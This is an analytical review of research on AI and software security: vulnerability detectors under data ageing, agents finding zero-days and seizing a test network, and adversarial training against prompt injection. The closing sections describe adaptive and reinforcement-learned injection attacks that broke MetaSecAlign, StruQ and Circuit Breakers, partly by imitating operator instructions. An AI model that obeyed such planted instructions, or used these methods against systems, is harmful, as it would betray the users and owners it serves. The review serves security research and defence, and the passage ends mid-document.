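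*Claudini* (2026) comes close to the opposite combination of views, preferring machine testers and doubting what retraining has achieved. In its experiments, AI agents wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published methods. The researchers then tried the results on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models. *Claudini* concludes that nobody should believe a claim about a defence until the defence has survived automated research of this kind.

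This doesn't show that retraining is useless, because the test measured only whether an attacker could make the model print one particular word, and the algorithms need access to the target's weights, which OpenAI keeps private. The experiments also bear on whether machines can replace human inventors. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning methods that people had published, and agents that began with only one of those methods did much worse. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may have held the agents back, since they had to run each attack in full before learning anything from it.

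### Where the two positions part

The two sides disagree on these questions of fact:

1. How much worse does a model become at detecting software flaws, and at writing safe code, as its training data ages?
2. Can models find software flaws that no dataset records, including flaws that depend on what one application's owner intended?
3. Does training an agent on known attacks protect it against new ones, even when the attacker adapts to the trained model?
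4. Can a developer find a new threat and deliver a fix to users before attackers make use of it?
5. Given the same task and similar resources, do people or programs find more successful attacks, and does either find attacks that the other misses?
6. When testers examine a whole agent system, with its tools, permissions and users, which failures does each kind of testing reveal?

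## What happens to vulnerability detection and code writing as training data ages

A model's weights do not change after release, so it can analyse a given function as well in its third year as in its first. But the code it has to deal with changes as programmers adopt new libraries and habits, and people discover new flaws. Few tests separate the age of a flaw from everything else that makes it hard to detect, which is necessary to measure how much these changes matter.

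### Why a random split flatters a detector

To train a detector, researchers collect code from before and after the patches linked in CVE records. They label the affected functions "vulnerable" before the fix and "not vulnerable" after it, and often add unrelated functions from the same project as more safe examples. The model then learns to predict the labels.

The researchers then test the model on functions they held back. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

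F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a project has 20 vulnerable functions. A detector flags 10 functions, and 5 of them are vulnerable. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33.

Many researchers choose the held-back functions at random, which makes the test too easy, partly because datasets contain near-duplicates. Maintainers often copy a fix into several supported versions of a program, so a single flaw can enter the dataset as three nearly identical functions. If 80% of functions go into training at random and one of the three copies lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the model has trained on at least one of the others. *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates can inflate scores by up to 40%.

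Wrong labels can inflate scores too. A security fix often changes functions unrelated to the flaw, and automatic labelling marks those as vulnerable. Some patches are also faulty. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that a widely used dataset labels as fixed, although the patch only partly repaired the flaw and introduced another. If the training and test sets contain the same kinds of mistake, a model can score well by reproducing them.

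A large language model's pretraining data may also include the test flaws, along with advisories and blog posts that explain them. When Nie and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the web server Nginx, both models correctly flagged some flaws that depended on parts of Nginx missing from their prompts. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized the program.

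A high score can be a poor guide to how well a detector works on other data. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained LineVul, a detector based on a small language model for code, on the BigVul dataset. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on held-back BigVul functions but 0.13 or less on three other historical datasets.

### Splitting by time

Splitting the data by time imitates how people use a detector. Suppose a researcher has ten flaws, disclosed one a month from January to October. In a random split, the model might train on the October flaw and be tested on the March one. In a split by time, it trains on the flaws from January to August and is tested on those from September and October. All three copies of the March fix are then in the training set.

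The researcher also has to choose which date to sort by. Maintainers may have quietly fixed the September flaw in July. Sorting by fix date would put that flaw in the training data, although nobody outside the project would have known in August that the change concerned security. Dou and colleagues therefore sort by disclosure date.

Even this split controls only the examples that the researcher adds. If the underlying language model has a training cutoff in December, its pretraining data may have included all ten flaws. Only flaws disclosed after December are certain to be new to the model, though the vulnerable code itself may have been public for years before anyone noticed the flaw.

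### Tests on flaws disclosed after training

To test detectors on new flaws, Lu and Lagaisse assembled VentiVul from 100 CVEs in the Linux kernel and 100 in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards. Of its 13,326 functions, 263 are vulnerable. LineVul's F1 fell from 0.91 on BigVul to 0.07 on VentiVul. The best of the specially trained detectors reached 0.09, and four general language models scored no higher than 0.054. A detector that flagged every function would score 0.039.

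Lu and Lagaisse also paired each vulnerable function with its patched version and counted how often a model labelled both correctly. No model did so for more than 6% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so the models presumably tended to give the same answer to two functions that look almost alike.

These models are small or old, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Each model was given one function at a time, and the general models had to answer in at most 384 tokens.

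Age explains only part of LineVul's fall, perhaps a small part. Vulnerable functions are rarer in VentiVul (2%) than in BigVul (6%), which lowers precision, but if LineVul had kept the same error rates, its F1 would still have been about 0.88. The change of dataset matters much more than this rarity, since LineVul did nearly as badly on the other historical collections. Results also differed by project. LineVul detected 76% of the Chromium CVEs and none of the Linux ones, although both sets were equally recent. VentiVul has no older Linux and Chromium flaws for comparison, so it is better evidence that earlier scores were inflated than that detectors get worse over time.

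Dozono, Engesser and colleagues compared models' performance on older and newer flaws within one dataset in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, presented at the ASE software engineering conference in 2025. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the files changed by each fix and asked which methods needed repair. The models' average F1 was 0.61 on 81 flaws in open-source Java programs with CVEs from before 2023, and 0.48 on 19 flaws with later CVEs. The drop was statistically significant on at least one measure for only two of the models, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

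This barely tests the effect of a training cutoff. All but one of the 19 later flaws date from 2023, and the models' cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024, so most of these flaws could have been in the training data.

Dozono and colleagues found a larger drop when they compared all 100 open-source flaws with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program. Average F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.37, and precision from 56% to 34%. Teamscale's code was unfamiliar to the models because it is private, even though the program is more than ten years old. The result suggests that a model's exposure to a program may matter more than the date of the flaw. However, it comes from one company's program, and Teamscale's flaws may be harder.

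In a study for a workshop at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found that three small models from 2024 tended to do better on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. The models had to judge how urgently an organisation should deal with each of 384 known vulnerabilities, across 12 styles of prompt and three trials. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that old and interim reports in the training data had misled the models about the earlier vulnerabilities, which raises the possibility that outdated knowledge can be worse than none. The study is limited evidence about detection, because the task was to set priorities, not to find flaws in code.

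### Reasoning and unfamiliar flaws

The detectors that did worst on VentiVul labeled code directly, without writing out any reasoning. A reasoning model first writes an analysis, for instance of how a use-after-free error might arise. Two research groups have trained small reasoning models to detect vulnerabilities, with more encouraging results.

Nie and colleagues trained VulnLLM-R, a seven-billion-parameter model, on analyses written by two larger models. They excluded some vulnerability types from the training data. In Python, VulnLLM-R's F1 was 0.723 over all types and 0.719 on the excluded types. A version trained to give only the answer scored higher over all types, at 0.797, but fell to 0.497 on the excluded types. Neither model's specialised training included Java, where VulnLLM-R scored 0.870 and the answer-only version scored 0.727.

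Reasoning alone was not enough. Another version was trained on the larger models' raw analyses, including those with wrong conclusions. In C, it scored 0.570 overall but 0.359 on unfamiliar types, whereas VulnLLM-R did slightly better on unfamiliar types than overall. The Python test was also small, with 142 functions. Nie and colleagues held back certain types of flaw from training, rather than flaws from later dates, so their result is only indirect evidence about ageing. It suggests that a model can apply what it has learned to flaws unlike its training examples.

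Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, ordered their examples by patch date, trained a model with four billion weights on the earliest 15,760, and tested it on the latest 1,970. They used reinforcement learning, with a second model grading the explanation as well as the answer. For each pair of vulnerable and patched code, the model had to identify the particular flaw in the first version and recognise that the second no longer had it. It succeeded on 22.6% of attempts, compared with 7.5% before this training. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model about 150 times larger, scored 22.5%.

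The underlying model's pretraining data might have included some of these flaws, so Li and colleagues added a test on CVEs patched after the cutoffs of all the models compared. The models ranked in much the same order as before, but only 31 pairs met the conditions, so a single pair moves a score by about three percentage points.

The same research casts doubt on how far VulnLLM-R's good results extend. The model succeeded on only 5.1% of attempts in Li and colleagues' main test. They had an interest in their own model doing better, but their test was also stricter. They found that when another model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly labeled code as vulnerable, it named the wrong type of flaw 65.5% of the time. A test that checks only the label would count those answers as successes.

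Together, the two projects make it plausible that reasoning detectors will get worse more slowly than pattern-matching ones as their training data ages. Neither project measures the rate of decline, and both concern models far smaller than those that have since found unknown flaws in Firefox and Linux.

### Retraining every two months

If detectors do age, developers can keep retraining them. Dou and colleagues simulated this with phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. They took vulnerable and fixed functions linked to CVEs from 2018 to 2024 and divided them into 42 two-month windows, with a median of 743 functions each. After training the model on one window, they tested it on the next, and also on earlier windows to see what it had forgotten.

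They compared eight strategies. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable and fixed functions. Without any special training, phi-2 scored 0.504 on the next window.

| Strategy | What the model trains on | Next window | Previous window | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-only | New functions only | 0.651 | 0.713 | 0.693 |
| Cumulative | All functions so far | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
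| Replay-1P | New functions and a sample from the previous window | 0.659 | 0.791 | 0.729 |
| Replay-3P | New functions and samples from the last three windows | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| CASR | New functions and older ones the model was unsure about or got wrong | 0.659 | 0.734 | 0.706 |
| Hybrid-CASR | As CASR, but balanced between vulnerable and fixed functions | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.710 |
| LB-CL | New functions, with more weight on the rarer label | 0.651 | 0.718 | 0.687 |
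| OLoRA | New functions, with limits on updates that could disturb earlier learning | 0.599 | 0.612 | 0.584 |

Dou and colleagues' Hybrid-CASR scored highest on new flaws, but only 0.016 above window-only training. Scores varied much more between windows, ranging from 0.539 to 0.714 for window-only training. One of its lowest scores was for May and June 2019, which Dou and colleagues connect with new kinds of processor flaw disclosed after the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Hybrid-CASR raised the score for those months to 0.598, still well below its average.

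Forgetting was mild. Among the leading strategies, Replay-1P lost the most, falling from 0.791 on the previous window to 0.729 on one from a year earlier, but it still did better on those old flaws than on new ones. The window-only and cumulative rows need care. Window-only training restarts from the original phi-2 each time, so there is no earlier training to forget. The cumulative strategy has the same score in every column, which suggests that its retention was not measured separately.

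Cumulative training also took much longer, averaging 138 minutes per window on one graphics processor, compared with 8.7 minutes for window-only training and 7.2 for Hybrid-CASR. It used sixteen times the computing time of window-only training for an improvement of 0.010. Training times would be far longer for a large model, but the comparison suggests that a developer can update a detector without repeating all its earlier training.

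More frequent updates did not improve scores when Dou and colleagues varied the length of the training window. Training on one month of data gave a score of 0.654 on the following month, while training on one year gave 0.669 on the following year. The longer windows supplied more examples, which may have offset the data's greater age, and there were only six yearly tests. Phi-2 came out in December 2023, so its pretraining probably included much of the test code, which could hide a decline that would appear on new code.

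### Old versions in new code

A model can introduce a vulnerability into a program without writing any vulnerable code. Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and a coding assistant often specifies which version to install. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended version 41.0.3 of a Python encryption library. That version has seven known vulnerabilities (CVEs) but installs without any warning.

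Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. When a model named software versions for a task, at least one had a known CVE in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the affected versions had flaws rated high or critical.

An old training cutoff explains only a minority of the cases, since the CVE was public before the model's cutoff in 72% to 91% of them. The models also favoured versions 9 to 31 months older than their training data, and all ten tended to choose the same risky versions.

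Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data. A version that has been out for years appears in many more tutorials and answers than last month's release, so a model that reproduces common patterns will tend to suggest the older one. A later cutoff would add newer versions to the data, but the newest would still be the rarest, so retraining alone may never get the model to suggest current versions. Many of the old versions also would not install or run with recent releases of Python.

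### Whether newer models write safer code

Early comparisons gave little reason to expect newer models to write safer code. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3 produced vulnerable code more often than their predecessors, GPT-3.5-turbo and CodeLlama. The study covered only eight models, which differed in many ways besides the age of their training data, and it presents the pattern only as a hypothesis.

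*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers models released up to August 2026. The researchers followed seven families of models through three generations each, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave 32 models 119 programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 answers per task from each model. They ran all 380,800 programs, first to check that they worked and then to see how they behaved under attack.

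In every family, the newest generation produced more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. Every family still had a gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was as wide as the one an earlier study reported for Llama, because its ability to write working code had improved almost as fast as its ability to write secure code.

Progress was also uneven across types of flaw. Most models still allowed log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records by inserting line breaks into the input. The newest proprietary models did worse than earlier ones on some memory and integer errors. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, even when the new model is better on average.

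These results are hard to attribute to the age of the data, because model generations also differ in size and training methods. They do suggest that fresher data is not enough, since models trained on data from 2025 or later still write code vulnerable to log injection, an old and well-documented weakness.

### Missing facts and missing skill

A model may fail because it lacks a fact, such as how many CVEs a certain library version has, or a skill, such as tracing a use-after-free error through several functions. One way to tell which is missing is to give the model the relevant information and see whether it then succeeds.

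The library versions pass this test. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable choices. Some of the facts the models needed were already in their training data, but the models had not used them reliably. A lookup solves that problem as well as the problem of facts missing from the training data, and it is usually quicker than retraining.

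Detection is different. Li and colleagues describe a Linux flaw, CVE-2025-21982, in which a function uses a value without checking whether it exists. Whether that is dangerous depends on another function, which can return nothing when memory runs out. A model that receives only the first function can't know this, and many of the failures on VentiVul may be of this kind. But Li and colleagues supplied the surrounding code in their own test, and even the best model failed on more than three-quarters of its attempts, so the models in that test mostly lacked skill rather than information about the program.

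Training on old data can teach that skill, which a lookup cannot supply. Li and colleagues trained a model only on earlier flaws, and its success rate on later ones tripled.

Some failures fit neither description. Santos de Moura and colleagues did not mention security in their tasks, so a model that wrote insecure code may still have been able to write a secure version. They recommend including secure library functions in the prompt, because models tend to use functions that appear there.

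In other cases, nobody has published the missing fact, such as whom the owner meant to let in. All the models that Li and colleagues compared did poorly on improper access control. Dozono and colleagues also found that the drop in F1 on private code was 27 percentage points for access control and 16 for injection flaws.

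## Whether frontier models find software flaws that no dataset records

The detectors that failed on recent Linux and Chromium flaws were small models that had to judge one function at a time. Larger models can work as agents that explore a whole program, run it and test their guesses. Since 2024, such agents have found many zero-days. These finds test the claim that a model trained on old data will miss new flaws, because no training data can include an advisory for a flaw that nobody knew about. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's researchers turned from benchmarks of old flaws to searches for new ones for this reason.

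A model that finds a zero-day cannot have memorised the answer, but it may already be familiar with the program. When Google's agent Big Sleep searched SQLite, a widely used database engine whose source code is public, the agent's developers remarked that it seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did. Such familiarity may help, since the models that Dozono and colleagues tested did much worse on a private program. Anthropic's team also tested Claude Mythos Preview on closed-source software. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled programs, searched it, and found flaws in browsers and operating systems. The makers had patched none of these flaws by April 2026, so outsiders could not yet check them.

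### How an agent searches

Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet access and ask the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads code until it has a hypothesis, such as that a function fails to check a number before using it. It then writes an input that should expose the problem and runs the program on it. If the problem doesn't appear, the model revises or drops the hypothesis. It finishes by stating that no flaw exists, or by reporting a flaw with an input that demonstrates it.

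The researchers run many copies of the model in parallel and assign each a different file so that they don't all report the same flaw. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting, and the researchers assign the most promising files first. A final copy reviews the reports and discards those that are real but trivial.

The older automatic method is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds the target millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Unlike a fuzzer, which needs no understanding of the code, an agent can reason about which inputs might expose a flaw.

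### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google Project Zero (2024) describes Big Sleep's first find in real software, a memory error in SQLite. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its developers gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension the developers had not installed, so the agent wrote a second test using a feature that was available. The second test crashed the program, but because of a slightly different flaw from the one it was meant to trigger.

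SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. Google's team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing and gave up after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for that target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

In 2025 Big Sleep found twenty more unknown flaws in open-source software, including the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert checked each one before Google reported it.

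DARPA, the US military's research agency, set stricter conditions in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second, the rules barred human help and rewarded teams for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists' systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43. Elsewhere, DARPA gives the share found as 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% figure is consistent with finding 54 flaws out of the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

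Planted flaws cannot have been in the training data, but whoever plants one probably bases it on a known type. The 18 real flaws that the systems also found are better evidence. Six were in programs written in C and twelve in Java, and the maintainers had independently discovered and patched one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026 in a follow-up with bonus prizes.

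DARPA calculated its average cost of about $152 per task by counting each successful proof, patch or report separately, so the cost per flaw was higher. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, including patching.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview describes finding software flaws on a much larger scale. The model found almost all of them with no human intervention after the first prompt. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up several flaws, including one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

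The totals are less certain. Carlini and colleagues describe thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but their hired experts had reviewed only 198 reports. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of these and were within one level in 98%, so few reports in that sample could be false. However, Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the rest. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. The 271 fixes in Firefox 150 are stronger evidence, because Mozilla maintains that code and has no reason to fix flaws that aren't real.

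Other groups have had similar results with other systems. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve zero-days announced that January in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Google released 1,072 security fixes in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and SecurityWeek reports that Google credits a Gemini-based agent. One flaw the agent found had been in the browser for 13 years.

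### A hardened network with no planted route

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a test on a simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI reports that in April, Mythos Preview had solved an easier, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

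GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned across systems, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier test networks had produced this behaviour.

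Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to alarms, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. The machines lacked patches issued since September 2026. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the models had no login details or internet connection.

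The result is weaker evidence about unknown software flaws than the OpenBSD and SQLite finds, because a route through a network can combine weak settings and familiar techniques with new discoveries. But AISI hadn't written a solution, and the models had to find one by research.

### Flaws disclosed after the cutoff

A search for zero-days cannot show what share of the flaws a model missed, because there is no complete list to check against. One remedy is to test the model on flaws disclosed only after its training cutoff. N-Day-Bench uses only such flaws (an "n-day" is a flaw that is already public, unlike a zero-day), so it needs new ones as models with later cutoffs appear.

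OpenAI made a similar comparison for turning known flaws into working attacks, which is a different skill from finding them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of older flaws. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have inflated such scores, so it built a second set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on these. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the older set and 5.5% on the newer one, or 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits.

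The drop may have causes other than missing training data. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not permit the required attack, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The newer set may also be harder in other ways. While working on the newer set, Astra discovered and used two other, previously unknown flaws.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* compares successive models on one flaw, a critical zero-day in V8 that was absent from their training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Later models found it for $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint sells automated testing and the comparison covers a single flaw, but few other tests hold the target constant while the models change.

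### New instances or new types

Nearly all the discoveries with public details are new instances of known types of flaw. Big Sleep's two best-known discoveries in SQLite were memory errors, and so were the main flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues also mention flaws that let someone bypass a login or forge a certificate, both long familiar to security researchers. Big Sleep's search for problems related to recent changes relied on known types of flaw recurring.

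Anthropic's team concentrated on memory errors because most critical software is written in languages prone to them, the easy ones have already been found, a tool can confirm them, and the team knew them well. Since the researchers chose where to look, this record does not show that models can find only known types of flaw.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a type. The OpenBSD flaw required two mistakes. The first was harmless by itself, and the second was in code that normal operation could not reach. The model found that the first made the second reachable. MITRE could easily classify the resulting flaw, but people had overlooked the combination for 27 years. If "new type" means a new entry in the CWE list, a model or a person could do very original work without ever producing one.

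These discoveries therefore refute the strong version of van der Baan's claim, that a model can find only flaws someone has documented. They don't show whether a model could identify a new type of flaw, as the first person to describe SQL injection did. Zero Energy comes closest to showing that one could, since Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques there, but a new technique may still exploit an old type of weakness.

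### Flaws that cause no crash

Memory errors suit AI agents partly because software can confirm them. Anthropic's team uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. The team reported 112 flaws to Firefox that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found. All of them were real, and the team had no false reports for FFmpeg.

An automatic check filters reports and also lets the agent see, during the search, whether it is making progress. Big Sleep's account of the SQLite problem was vague until the program crashed, and became precise afterwards. The crash came from a check that SQLite's programmers had written into the test version. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded proof that a flaw existed, and Zero Energy had a definite goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. The best-documented successes therefore all come from tasks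 with a clear signal of success.

Logic errors usually give no such signal. The program runs normally but does something its owner did not intend, such as letting in a user who should stay out. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm these errors with the near-perfect reliability they have for memory errors. But they report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, and that it found many logic flaws in web applications. They support this with few public cases. One, made public on the day of their report, is a critical flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass a certificate check. They give no rate of false reports for logic flaws.

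The twelve real Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge are further evidence that agents can find flaws other than memory errors, which Java normally prevents. Testers can also write their own check when they know the rule the software should follow. For example, a script can try to log in without a password and record whether it succeeds.

That is harder when the rule is specific to one owner. A model can infer what a login page is for because nearly all login pages serve the same purpose, but the code of van der Baan's online shop may not show that the discount should apply only once. Anthropic and Google both use a second agent to review the first one's reports, which helps with careless errors, but two agents with the same information may misunderstand the owner's intentions in the same way.

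### What the models miss

The number of flaws found in Firefox or Linux is a poor guide to the share that models miss, but the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge allow a rough estimate. The finalists together missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws, or 23%, though they used models that are now well over a year old.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives more recent figures from FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the lower three levels. These scores measure whether a model achieved a concrete goal, so a model that found a flaw but could not use it might still have failed. Mythos Preview had that difficulty with Linux. In several thousand scans, it found flaws that an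 attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack.

Whether a model finds a flaw also depends on chance. The run that found the main OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers couldn't have known in advance which of the thousand runs it would be. If each run independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs will all miss it with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A program may therefore still contain flaws as serious as the one found, and another thousand runs, paid for by either an attacker or a defender, could reveal them.

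Mozilla's statement that no category of flaw is beyond the model is hard to reconcile with the elite challenges, unless those challenges are difficult because the flaws are hard to exploit, not hard to find. Mozilla was also describing its own browser, whose code it publishes and whose defects people have studied for decades. The discoveries are weakest as evidence about private business software, where the relevant rules may be unwritten and known only to the people who run it.

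### Newer data or better reasoning

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI takes a similar view of the wider trend, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's comparison with its earlier models fits this explanation. On roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced only one crash above the second-lowest of five severity grades, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs.

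Newer models usually also have newer training data, so the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations. None of these accounts compares copies of one model trained with and without recent vulnerability records. But the age of the flaws is evidence against newer data as the main cause. The OpenBSD code had been available for 27 years, so earlier models could have trained on it too. The difference was that a newer model could work out the code's consequences. OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. On the flaws from summer 2026, which Astra was unlikely to have memorised, it more than tripled the better of Sol's scores.

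Fresh vulnerability data from outside the model has also helped. According to Google Cloud, Big Sleep found a second SQLite flaw in 2025 after Google's analysts passed on intelligence that attackers were about to use it. Google also built a knowledge base from Chrome's history of code changes and past CVEs to give its models information missing from their training, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google added more models and a "critic" agent to review the results as well, but it has not published how much each addition contributed.

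## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

A model searching code for flaws can find ones its training data never described, because the code does not change in response. But an agent under attack faces an opponent who can study it and look for attacks its training did not cover. Adversarial training is therefore much more useful if it teaches resistance to attacks in general, rather than only to attacks like those in the training set.

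### How adversarial training works

The developer collects planted instructions that hijack the agent in simulated tasks, then trains the agent to do what the user asked despite them.

Developers can make that update in several ways. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent does without planted text, then trains it to take the same actions when the text is present. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. MetaSecAlign was trained with a third method, in which the model learns to prefer responses that serve the user over those that serve the attacker.

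The standard formula for adversarial training comes from research on image recognition:

min over θ of E[ max over d in A of L(θ, t, d) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, t is a task, d is the planted text, and A is the set of all texts an attacker could plant. L is the loss, which is high when the agent obeys the planted text or fails the user's task. The inner maximum finds the planted text that gives the current model the highest loss on a given task. E averages that worst-case loss over all the tasks, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average as low as possible.

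A developer who follows the formula literally has to search for the worst attacks again after each update to the weights, because the worst attack on the new weights may be different. Many developers instead search once and train on the resulting list, which amounts to replacing A with a few attacks that worked on the old weights. Suppose an agent falls for one trick in 60% of tasks and for another in 30%. Training on a list of examples of the first trick might cut that trick's success rate to 1%, and a test drawn from the same list would measure only that 1%. An attacker who switched to the second trick would still succeed in 30% of tasks.

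Even the full loop depends on how well the search finds strong attacks. With images, a developer can use calculus to work out how to change each pixel to raise the loss, so finding strong attacks takes little compute. Text changes only in whole tokens, and Nasr and colleagues call the equivalent methods for text unreliable. A developer working with text is so left to train against the strongest attack found, which may be much weaker than the strongest that exists. For example, *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model against a version of MetaSecAlign with standard reinforcement learning, but the attacker stopped exploring and its average reward stayed near zero. After *PISmith* changed the training to keep the attacker exploring, the reward rose steadily. Someone who had run only the first attacker might have concluded that the defence was sound.

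### Three trained defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of three defences that trained models on attacks prepared in advance. They tested one of these, MetaSecAlign, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as handling email, travel bookings and Slack messages. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 2% of cases.

The researchers then ran an adaptive search that kept a pool of candidate attacks. At each step, a language model rewrote some of them into eight new attacks. The program tried these on the defended agent, and a second model scored each from 1 to 10 on how close it came to succeeding. The scores and the agent's responses guided the next rewrite. With this search, the share of cases in which an attack succeeded rose from 2% to 96%.

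To test StruQ, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to make the defended model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. The attacking model succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the high-priority instructions that a system's operator would normally write. The same method also succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers, although that defence mainly targets jailbreaks.

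Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defences offer essentially no protection against an attacker who adapts. The results support this conclusion for an attacker with ample computing power. They don't show how much harder the training made the attacker's job, because the researchers set out to learn only whether each defence could be broken. All three defences relied on attacks prepared before training, so the tests are strong evidence against training on a fixed list. They don't show whether a developer who keeps searching for new attacks can do better.

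### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

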